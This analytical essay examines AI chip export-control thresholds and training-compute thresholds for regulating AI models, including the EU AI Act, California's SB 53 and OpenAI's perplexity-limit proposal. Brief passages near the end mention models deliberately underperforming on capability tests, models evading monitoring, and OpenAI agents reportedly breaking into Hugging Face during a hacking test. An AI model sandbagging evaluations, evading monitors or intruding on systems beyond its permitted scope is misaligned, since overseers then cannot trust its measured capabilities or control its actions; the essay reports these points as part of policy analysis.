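It is unlikely that any military task needs exactly this combination of peak speed and chip-to-chip links. The order of events also suggests that the government chose Nvidia's A100 first and then wrote a formula that covered it, much as the Commerce Department had taken the 1988 supercomputer level from the Cray-1. In late August 2022, Nvidia told its investors that the government now required a licence to sell the A100 and its successor, the H100, to China and Russia, along with any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak speed and chip-to-chip links. Six weeks later the bureau published a general rule with the same two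 tests, and its press release mentioned the earlier "company-specific restrictions" on chips for AI.

If officials wanted to hold Chinese AI companies at roughly the level of mid-2022, it was sensible to base the threshold on the best chip then in wide use. But the formula fits weapons simulation badly. A chip that worked only on 64-bit numbers would need 75 trillion operations per second to reach the threshold of 4,800. It could therefore be three times as fast as the A100 at a warhead calculation and still not count as an advanced chip.

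### American chips in Chinese weapons laboratories

There is good evidence that Chinese weapons designers have used American chips. In January 2023 the Wall Street Journal published a review of purchases by the China Academy of Engineering Physics, the country's main nuclear weapons laboratory, which the United States had blacklisted in 1997. Data Center Dynamics' *China's nuclear weapons lab has bought US chips for years despite bans* recounts the newspaper's finding that the academy had obtained chips from Intel, Nvidia and similar companies at least a dozen times since 2020, through resellers in China. At least 34 of the academy's research papers over a decade mentioned using American chips, and nuclear experts judged that at least seven of these were about maintaining nuclear weapons.

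According to Straight Arrow News, many of the chips went to a laboratory for computational fluid dynamics, a field that includes modelling nuclear explosions. In *Chinese nuclear-weapons institute uses Intel, Nvidia hardware despite US tech ban*, Thubron identified the chips as Xeon Gold processors, which are common in office servers, and GeForce RTX cards, which Nvidia sells mainly for video games.

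In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul on Reports China’s Top Nuclear Weapons Lab Used Restricted American Tech*, the committee's chairman, Michael McCaul, said the reports showed that American technology was "supporting China's nuclear weapons lab". That is a fair reading, but the purchases do little to support either of the new thresholds, because none of these products came near the 2022 limit for links between chips. The laboratory was buying ordinary hardware, though it could presumably have asked its resellers for something faster. This does not prove that ordinary chips were enough for everything it did, since it may have had faster machines from other sources and the papers may describe its less demanding work.

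They would have been enough for a good deal of weapons simulation. A Xeon Gold processor of that period has a theoretical peak of one to two trillion 64-bit operations per second, which is about the Cox Committee's figure for three-dimensional warhead models. A server usually holds two of these processors.

The evidence on hypersonic missiles is similar. In April 2021 the Washington Post reported that a military research centre in south-west China was simulating the heat and drag on hypersonic vehicles with a supercomputer that used chips from Phytium, a Chinese company. Phytium designed its chips with American software and had a Taiwanese factory make them. The University of Colorado Boulder (2021) posted an article explaining that the trade was legal and hard to regulate, because a chip for a commercial data centre can also power a military supercomputer. That week the United States blacklisted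 Phytium and six other Chinese organisations involved in supercomputing. The Bureau of Industry and Security later wrote that computing centres of this kind worked on stealth, space planes, hypersonic missiles and nuclear weapons.

The Phytium case explains one of the more important changes in 2022. A ban on American exports does not cover a chip that a Chinese company designs and a Taiwanese factory makes. The 2022 rule therefore claimed authority over foreign-made products that depend on American software or equipment, if they are going to any of 28 listed organisations or any Chinese supercomputer.

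The newspaper did not report how long the same simulations would have taken on slower machines. But a single A100 is more than 500 times as fast as the computers that the 1998 Stanford study listed for modelling turbulence around aircraft in extreme conditions. Hypersonic flight is harder to model, partly because the air becomes hot enough to react chemically, but it would take a great deal of extra computation to occupy a machine 500 times as fast.

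### Whether denial needs an estimate

The government's argument did not depend on such comparisons. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, and now had to keep "as large a lead as possible". The Bureau of Industry and Security cited this policy in 2023 when it answered comments on the first rule. If the aim is a general lead in computing, officials have to know which chips would help China catch up, rather than how fast a computer a missile designer needs.

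The bureau also argued that it could no longer separate civilian buyers from military ones. China's policy of military-civil fusion encourages companies, universities and the armed forces to share technology, so an American seller often cannot tell where a chip will end up. An official had said much the same in 1995, but the government still chose to set a separate threshold for military buyers then, whereas the 2022 rule applied one limit to all of China.

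This position is coherent. It drops the 1995 study's first premise, that certain very important problems cannot be solved without fast computers, and relies more on the premise that governments can control the supply. The bureau was much better placed to do that than its predecessors. It described its targets as "key gateway items" that China could not make for itself, and in 2022 this was largely true of the best AI chips. A few companies designed them and most were made in Taiwan, whereas the workstations of 1995 had come from many makers and dealers.

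But the argument doesn't determine where to set the threshold. Slower chips also add to a country's general capacity, so the same reasoning would justify 2,400 or 1,200 as easily as 4,800. Without an estimate of how much computing military uses need, officials based the threshold on the chips already on sale.

One critic told the bureau that Chinese military systems mostly use older chips made in China, which American controls hardly affect. The critic expected that if China came to need advanced chips for AI weapons, it would make them, though slowly and at considerable cost. The bureau conceded that some weapons may not use the most advanced chips, but replied that such chips were "critical" for the most advanced weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, and for the supercomputers used to help design them.

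The two sides were partly talking about different things, since a missile's guidance system can run on an old chip even if its designers used a supercomputer. But the critics' point also seems to hold for much design work. American laboratories used computers far slower than one A100 to design the warheads now in service, so a country that wants similar weapons can do the calculations on chips that no current rule covers.

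The best reply to the critics is Milhollin's earlier point that the American designers could test their weapons. China has not exploded a nuclear device since 1996. The bureau cited an intelligence assessment that China intended to at least double its stockpile within a decade. If that expansion involves new designs, and not just more copies of tested ones, the controls could hinder it somewhat. The critics are probably right about the minimum requirement, and the government is probably right that more computing would still help. The 2022 rule does not specify how much it would help, or with which weapons.

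Officials may have had a better answer than the one they published. Another commenter asked the bureau to release the policy justifications for its controls on electronics and computers, or at least to show them to its technical advisers. The bureau said it tried to share such background with the advisers, particularly in closed sessions. GAO had met the same difficulty in 1998.

### From 2023 to 2026

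Within weeks of the 2022 rule, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which needed no licence. It did arithmetic as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. In October 2023 the government removed the limit on links between chips and added one on performance density, as the National Law Review reported. Performance density is the product of a chip's speed and bit length, now called total processing performance (TPP), divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The density limit prevents buyers from getting round the TPP limit of 4,800 by using many small chips that each fall below it.

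Export Compliance Daily quoted the bureau's reason, that some chips below the old limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". That use is open-ended, because almost any chip is useful for training if a buyer has enough of them. The strictest density limit was 5.92. The A100, with an area of 826 square millimetres, has a density of 6.04, again just above the limit. A second, lower group of limits began at a TPP of 2,400 for chips of moderate density, and Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368.

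The table compares the speeds of these chips and two later ones at the two kinds of arithmetic. The 64-bit speeds exclude the special matrix units.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | 64-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Position for sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 9.7 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 9.7 | No licence needed until the 2023 rule |
| H20 | 2,368 | About 1 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
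| H200 | 15,832 | 34 | Case-by-case review from January 2026 |
| B300 | Over 50,000 | A little over 1 | Too fast for case-by-case review |

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence too, because Chinese buyers might use it in a supercomputer. This reason is weak at 64 bits, since it would take about 100,000 H20s to reach the 64-bit limit of 100 petaflops. But about 4,500 would reach the alternative limit of 200 petaflops at 32 bits. That summer the government let sales resume in return for 15% of the revenue.

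In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the U.S. government. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed. The new threshold was more than four times the 2022 level and fell between the H200 and Nvidia's newer generation, so it too appears to have been based on Nvidia's product range.

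The result was nearly the opposite of what a government mainly worried about warhead calculations would have chosen. Such a government would have been more willing to release the B300 than the H200, because the H200 is more than 20 times as fast at the ordinary 64-bit arithmetic used in weapons simulation. Nvidia gave up most of that ability in the B300 to make room for AI work.

Remote access was another way around the thresholds, as it had been in the 1980s. By 2023 Chinese companies could rent advanced chips in foreign data centres without importing any. The bureau said that year that it was concerned and still considering what to do. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created a worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

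Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November 2026. Sellers anywhere need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Computing is significant above a combined TPP of 12 million, and linked data centres count as one. Data centres already providing that much have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also formally withdraws most of the AI Diffusion Rule, and extends chip licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that buyers there will pass chips on.

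A combined TPP of 12 million is about 2,400 A100s or 760 H200s. The 64-bit performance at that total depends heavily on the chip. The H200s would supply about 26 petaflops, five times the peak of Tianhe-1A, whereas B300s with the same combined TPP would supply less than half a petaflop. This variation matters less because a weapons laboratory is unlikely to run secret design programs in someone else's data centre.

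The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives the rule's purpose as preventing anyone from getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. It does not mention nuclear weapons, missiles or any other specific military use. Morrison Foerster describes the wider aim since 2022 as limiting Chinese companies' access to computing for developing and running the most advanced AI models, for civilian as well as military purposes.

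## Training-compute thresholds and dangerous AI capabilities

Chip controls limit the hardware that an AI company can buy. Since October 2023, governments have also placed legal duties on companies according to how much computing they use to train a model. These duties are meant to catch models with dangerous capabilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Lawmakers therefore had to ask, much as export officials did in the 1990s, how much computing a dangerous use requires.

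### Counting operations

A language model consists largely of billions of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer reads text in small pieces called tokens, each a short word or part of a longer one, and adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes its prediction. Working out the adjustment takes about four more operations. This gives a simple estimate:

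training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Meta published both figures for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

One can also estimate training compute from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that an Nvidia A100 running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, 10,000 of these chips would take 20 weeks to train Llama 3.1 and about a year to reach 10^26, the threshold in most of the American rules. Real training takes longer because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

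A threshold on total training compute avoids one weakness of the Mtops rules, which limited computer speed. A weapons designer could stay below the speed limit by running a slower computer for longer. An AI developer who trains for longer on slower chips, or spreads the work over more of them, still reaches the same total. But the total doesn't measure how well the developer used the compute.

### The thresholds and the reasons for them

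| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the government about training plans, security and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US export rule on model weights (January 2025) | 10^26 | Get a licence to send an unpublished model's parameters abroad | Abandoned in May 2025 |
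| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Much the same as California's | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Nobody had shown that a dangerous capability begins at any of these levels. Nobody could have shown it for the executive order's general threshold, because there was no model to test. Heim and Koessler report that no company had officially reached 10^26 by July 2024, and that the threshold was meant to capture future models as a precaution. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a legal article that Heim co-wrote, argues that more capable models are likely to have dangerous capabilities that nobody has yet observed.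 If so, it makes sense for a government to ask for warning before a company trains a model larger than any that exists. But this reasoning would set the threshold just above the largest existing model, however much compute that model used.

The European threshold is instead based on how a model ranks against other models. The AI Act places extra duties on models with "high impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The National Academies subpanel made a similar proposal in 1991, to control only the fastest few percent of computers.

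By 2024, a handful of models, including GPT-4, had probably been trained with more than 10^25 operations. Heim and Koessler thought that models trained with this much compute might already show warning signs of some dangerous capabilities, although some of their developers had tested for such capabilities and reported none. That possibility is a fair reason to check the developers' claims, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 was dangerous or that a model trained with half as much compute was safe.

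The export rule of January 2025 treated the parameters of large models as controlled goods. Officials feared that foreign users could use these models for cyber attacks or to develop weapons of mass destruction, but they did not identify a model trained with more than 10^26 operations that could be used for either and one trained with fewer that could not. They exempted published models and unpublished ones less capable than the best published model. The exemption follows the same logic as the lower bound in the 1995 Stanford study, since there is little point in requiring a license for something a foreign buyer can download.

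California and New York adopted the figure of 10^26 after the federal government dropped it. California's law defines the harm it is meant to prevent, roughly an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, but it doesn't connect that harm to a number of operations. From 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to change the law's definition of the models it covers.

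### The biological threshold

The executive order's second threshold, 10^23, covered models trained primarily on biological sequences, such as strings of DNA letters or amino acids. Biologists use these models to predict what a protein does or to design a new one. The fear was that someone could use such a model to design a toxin or a more dangerous virus.

According to Heim and Koessler, specialised biological tools generally take about a hundredth as much computing to train as general models, so the general threshold would have missed them all. Officials therefore wanted a lower threshold for biology, but a hundredfold difference doesn't explain why they set it a thousand times lower.

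Soon after the order, Epoch AI, a research group that keeps records of AI training runs, surveyed biological sequence models and found one above 10^23. This was xTrimoPGLM, a Chinese protein model with 100 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on about a trillion tokens, which by the usual formula comes to 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Two better-known models soon passed the threshold by more. ESM3, a protein model that the American company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took about 1.1 × 10^24. Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute in California, has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion DNA letters:

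6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is 22 times the threshold. But Evo 2's developers had left out the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants, and the finished model was poor at predicting the proteins of human viruses. If they had replaced some of the bacterial DNA with the same amount of viral DNA, the model would have been more worrying but would have used the same training compute. A threshold in FLOP doesn't account for the choice of training data, which probably mattered most for safety.

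Models trained with no more than about the threshold amount of computing have also shown a striking capability. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford announced that they had used such models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. They started with the original Evo, whose training took a little over 10^22 FLOP, and a small version of Evo 2, whose training took roughly 10^23, and trained both further on one family of viruses. This isn't a dangerous capability, because such viruses are harmless to people.

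Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense for biology. Researchers had hardly established whether biological tools improve predictably with more computing, and data quality matters much more for these tools than for general models. Too many laboratories could also afford to cross the threshold. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^25 operations at about $7 million in rented chips, so 10^23 operations would cost about $70,000, which an ordinary university grant could cover.

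The word "primarily" was also a problem, because it excluded general models trained mostly on ordinary text from the lower threshold, however capable they were in biology. Yet a chatbot that can guide a beginner through laboratory work may be a greater concern than a protein model that only a specialist can use. None of the other rules in the table has a separate biological threshold.

### Compute as a first filter

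Heim and Koessler, who defend the thresholds, concede most of this. They call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk", and connect the two through three imperfect links. More computing tends to reduce a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Lower loss tends to come with greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring more risk.

They therefore recommend using the threshold only as an initial filter. A model above it gets closer attention, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, and the results determine which precautions the company must take. Governments use similarly crude filters elsewhere. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires an online platform to assess its risks once it has 45 million monthly users in the EU, although reaching that number does not itself make a platform harmful.

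Training compute has several advantages as a legal threshold. A company can estimate it before training starts, so the law can apply before the model exists. A cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the company's data or methods. Training costs rise with compute, so the duties fall mainly on companies that can afford them. With a given method, a company that cuts its compute to escape the law gets a worse model.

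Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led Cohere's research lab, criticized the thresholds in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her as calling the link from compute to risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and fixed thresholds "shortsighted". One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a large 2023 model. Within a year, Meta's Llama 3 8B surpassed it with less than a twentieth of the parameters.

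The difference is smaller when measured in training FLOP. Falcon's developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, which took roughly 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP, or about a fifth as much. That is still a large reduction in under a year.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's paper lacks nuance about what the thresholds are for. They have a point, since a threshold used as a filter can work even if compute is only fairly loosely related to risk. If it catches a harmless model, the company loses some time and money on tests, and under the EU's rules it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. It is more serious if a dangerous model falls below the threshold, because then nobody has to test it. Hooker's criticism is therefore strongest if the most capable models can be trained with less compute than the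 threshold.

### How fast the requirement falls

Better training methods steadily reduce the computing needed for a given ability. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI and MIT estimated from a decade of language models that the compute for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At the central estimate, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP needs

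10^26 × (1/2)^(24/8) = 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP

two years later. A threshold fixed at 10^26 would then miss it by a factor of eight.

Estimates of the current rate differ widely. The LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that the computing needed to match a capability that a leading model has already shown might fall by a factor of 60 a year, or halve every two months. A commenter objected that the result depends on models such as xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama, whose developers had used a great deal of computing to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with much less. The commenter expected the same method to give a result similar to earlier estimates if those models were excluded.

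| Time for the requirement to halve | Reduction per year | What 10^26 becomes after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 3 × 10^25 |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 1.25 × 10^25 |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| 2 months | 60 times | 2.8 × 10^22 |

The commenter is probably right that the highest rate doesn't describe progress among the most efficient companies. But a regulator also has to worry about the companies that are catching up, since a dangerous capability is no safer when the fifth company reaches it than when the first does.

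On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published better evidence than any of these estimates. Most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capability, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) and others reported. Many took considerably less. These figures include training after the main run. Early in 2025, the company had said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took less than 10^26 FLOP but that its future models would be much bigger.

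The disclosure doesn't cover every model. Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, that the disclosure is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having taken more than 10^26 operations to train. Even so, a threshold that was above every officially reported model in 2024 was missing some of the best models two years later. Missing strong models is the serious failure for a filter, so this supports Hooker's argument.

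Anthropic itself concluded that the threshold should be lower. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company had regarded 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and had recommended 10^25 since June 2026. The new figure is roughly in line with the older estimate of progress, a halving every eight months, which would have reduced the equivalent of 10^26 to about 6 × 10^24 between the executive order of October 2023 and June 2026. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because it believes its training is more efficient than theirs.

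He also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. If he is right, a model below the threshold had already done damage. The claim is hard to check because developers keep their training compute secret, and McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic cannot see its rivals' figures.

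Lowering a threshold increases the number of models it covers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 81 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028 and that 165 would exceed 10^25, with the count growing faster each year. Still, an agency can probably read 165 safety reports, and 165 is far fewer than the tens of thousands of supercomputer sites the National Academies subpanel had feared.

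In *H200*, James Lewis compares chip controls with the earlier export rules. He recalls that buyers could get around the Mtops thresholds by combining uncontrolled chips, and that officials constantly had to update the levels as foreign products improved. Training-compute thresholds largely avoid the first problem because they count the work of all the chips together. They also need updating, but better algorithms are a reason to lower them, whereas officials raised the Mtops levels because fast computers became common. Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise a training threshold, for instance if tests show that models just above it are harmless.

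ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* looks further back, to CoCom, and concludes that it worked. The first parallel it draws with today's controls on computing is that both are hard to enforce. It also says the comparison is limited, because the United States did not see communist China as a geopolitical rival in the 1950s and now views China more as it then viewed the Soviet Union.

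### Gains that the total misses

Developers improve a model in several ways after pretraining, the main training run. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and the computer adjusts its parameters to favour the attempts that succeed. OpenAI used this method to produce its reasoning models, o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering.

The table compares four OpenAI models. The scores come from 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's analysis. The comparison of losses for o3 comes from Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

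| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Starting point for comparison | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower (better) | 137 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

o3 gained 22 points over GPT-4o with hardly any improvement in pretraining. Epoch AI, which gives o1 nearly the same score, finds that the best score rose by six points a year among models that do not reason in this way and by 14 a year after reasoning models appeared. At the slower rate, a 22-point gain would have taken more than three and a half years. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, around the time the leading companies turned to reinforcement learning.

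In 2024, Heim and Koessler thought improvements after pretraining were unlikely to let a model skip several generations. They recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because the later stages used so little compute. That now looks like poor advice. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that OpenAI's pretraining results barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its models improved a great deal.

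The EU's and California's laws handle this better because both count computing used for further training. But Anthropic's figures also include that training, and most of its 2026 models are still below 10^26 operations. Counting the later stages helps only a little when they add so much capability per operation.

Distillation is another way to stay below a threshold. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, so the small model acquires some of the ability without the large model's training compute. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released several small models trained on about 800,000 examples produced with the help of its large reasoning model, R1. One had 32 billion parameters and beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests. DeepSeek had started from an Alibaba model trained on about 18 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the extra training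 added very little compute. The total is well below even the European threshold.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines legal answers to such loopholes. The EU's act suggests counting the computing used to generate synthetic training data, and the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. A rule like New York's covers a distilled model because of the model its abilities came from, which is a better guide to what it can do than its own training compute. Such a rule is also harder to enforce, because an outsider can collect a model's answers without telling anyone.

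A user can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each problem. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this could make training-compute thresholds unworkable, since a model below the threshold might match one above it. He notes that a model like GPT-4 might make poor use of most of the computing if given 100,000 times the usual amount, because its performance levels off and researchers need time to get past each plateau. But he also shows a case in which performance kept rising as the computing increased 10,000-fold.

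Adding this computing to the training total wouldn't solve the problem. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 1,000-token answer from a model the size of Llama 3.1 takes about 8 × 10^14 operations. Ten thousand times that is 8 × 10^18, or roughly a five-millionth of the computing that trained the model. That much extra computing could greatly change the answer while barely changing the total. Ord suggests that a second, lower threshold might save the approach, but a rule that takes account of computing at the time of use has to depend on both the model and what the user does with it.

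*Beyond Training* (2026) found that every existing threshold applies to training compute and that none creates a duty based on the computing used to run a model. It still describes the thresholds as useful for picking out models for attention. That seems right if the threshold is low enough to catch the leading models, but a threshold of 10^26 operations no longer reliably does so.

### Triggers based on measured capability

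A government or company can instead test what a model does and act on the result. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its new model Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, though no compute threshold required it to. It gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software.

The decision was based on measurements. *How good is Mythos?* describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which a model must carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated computer network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every step in at least one of its ten attempts. Anthropic also reported that the model had completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. These results are direct evidence about whether someone could use the model to do harm, whereas a training total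 of 10^26 operations is at best a hint.

Companies use similar triggers for less drastic decisions. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as the larger Claude Opus 5, after its assessments led it to treat the two models' abilities as equivalent. If Anthropic had set protections by model size, Sonnet 5.5 might have had weaker ones.

Testing has its own weaknesses, which Heim and Koessler described in 2024. A model that fails a test may still have the ability, since a differently worded request might bring it out. Developers can choose easy tests, and a model might deliberately underperform. Outsiders cannot repeat the tests without access to the model and considerable expertise.

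The other weakness of testing is that a company can test a model only after training at least part of it, and by then a thief can steal the parameters or the company's own staff may be using it. With a compute threshold, regulators can require good security before training begins. Heim and Koessler therefore want to use compute to choose which models to test, and the test results to decide what to do about them. This is sensible, but models that never reach the compute threshold would not have to be tested.

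A capability test still requires someone to choose a number. They must decide whether a model is too dangerous to release when it completes all 32 steps or only 25, and whether it must do so in one attempt out of ten or in all of them. But security specialists can at least argue about what an attacker could do with 25 steps, whereas a figure of 10^25 operations gives them no useful basis for that argument.

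### The perplexity proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen and falls between compute and capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), recommended that AI companies compare their models by perplexity, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea.

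If p_1, p_2 and so on up to p_n are the probabilities that the model gave to the n tokens that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_n) ÷ n.

A perfect predictor would score zero. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 when OpenAI measured its models on a sample of its own source code. Perplexity is e raised to the power of this score, or about 2.7, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

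Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, at which a model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. He proposed that companies agree not to pass certain limits until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on log-perplexity accounts for better pretraining methods. If a company halves the computing needed to reach a given log-perplexity, a model trained to that level is just as close to the limit as before, even though its training used half as many operations.

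However, the limit is not based on a known danger. Pachocki extrapolated from recent progress and wrote of the capabilities he expected, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

Log-perplexity per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its score for each token. Suppose two models both give the right word a probability of one in 16. If the first treats the word as one token, its log-perplexity is ln 16, or 2.77. If the second splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of one in four, its average is 1.39. The predictions are equally good,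 but the second model appears much closer to the limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this particular distortion, and OpenAI staff said adjusting for it was not hard.

A limit on perplexity is easier to game than a compute threshold. Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that a model which never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity and could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Under a compute threshold, such tricks would not help, because a company cannot make its training total look smaller by making its model predict badly.

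Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness, published Anthropic's own figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks in using it for a limit. First, loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, so a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Second, companies could easily make their loss look worse. Third, a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. As 凤凰网科技 reported, Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to recent incidents.

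The comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 is the strongest of these objections because it uses real models and OpenAI's own losses. A proof in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) also supports this objection by showing that perplexity can be an unsuitable measure for choosing between models. Pachocki had foreseen part of the difficulty. He listed advances outside pretraining among the proposal's problems and wanted limits based on "perplexity and other measurements".

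Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to the harms that worry him, but they are harder to measure and can't be measured until a model has been trained.

Larsen and colleagues would still adopt a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judged whether companies complied. They would prefer to restrict research on better training methods as well, because companies could otherwise keep improving their methods while the limit held and quickly make up much of the lost progress once someone lifted or broke it.
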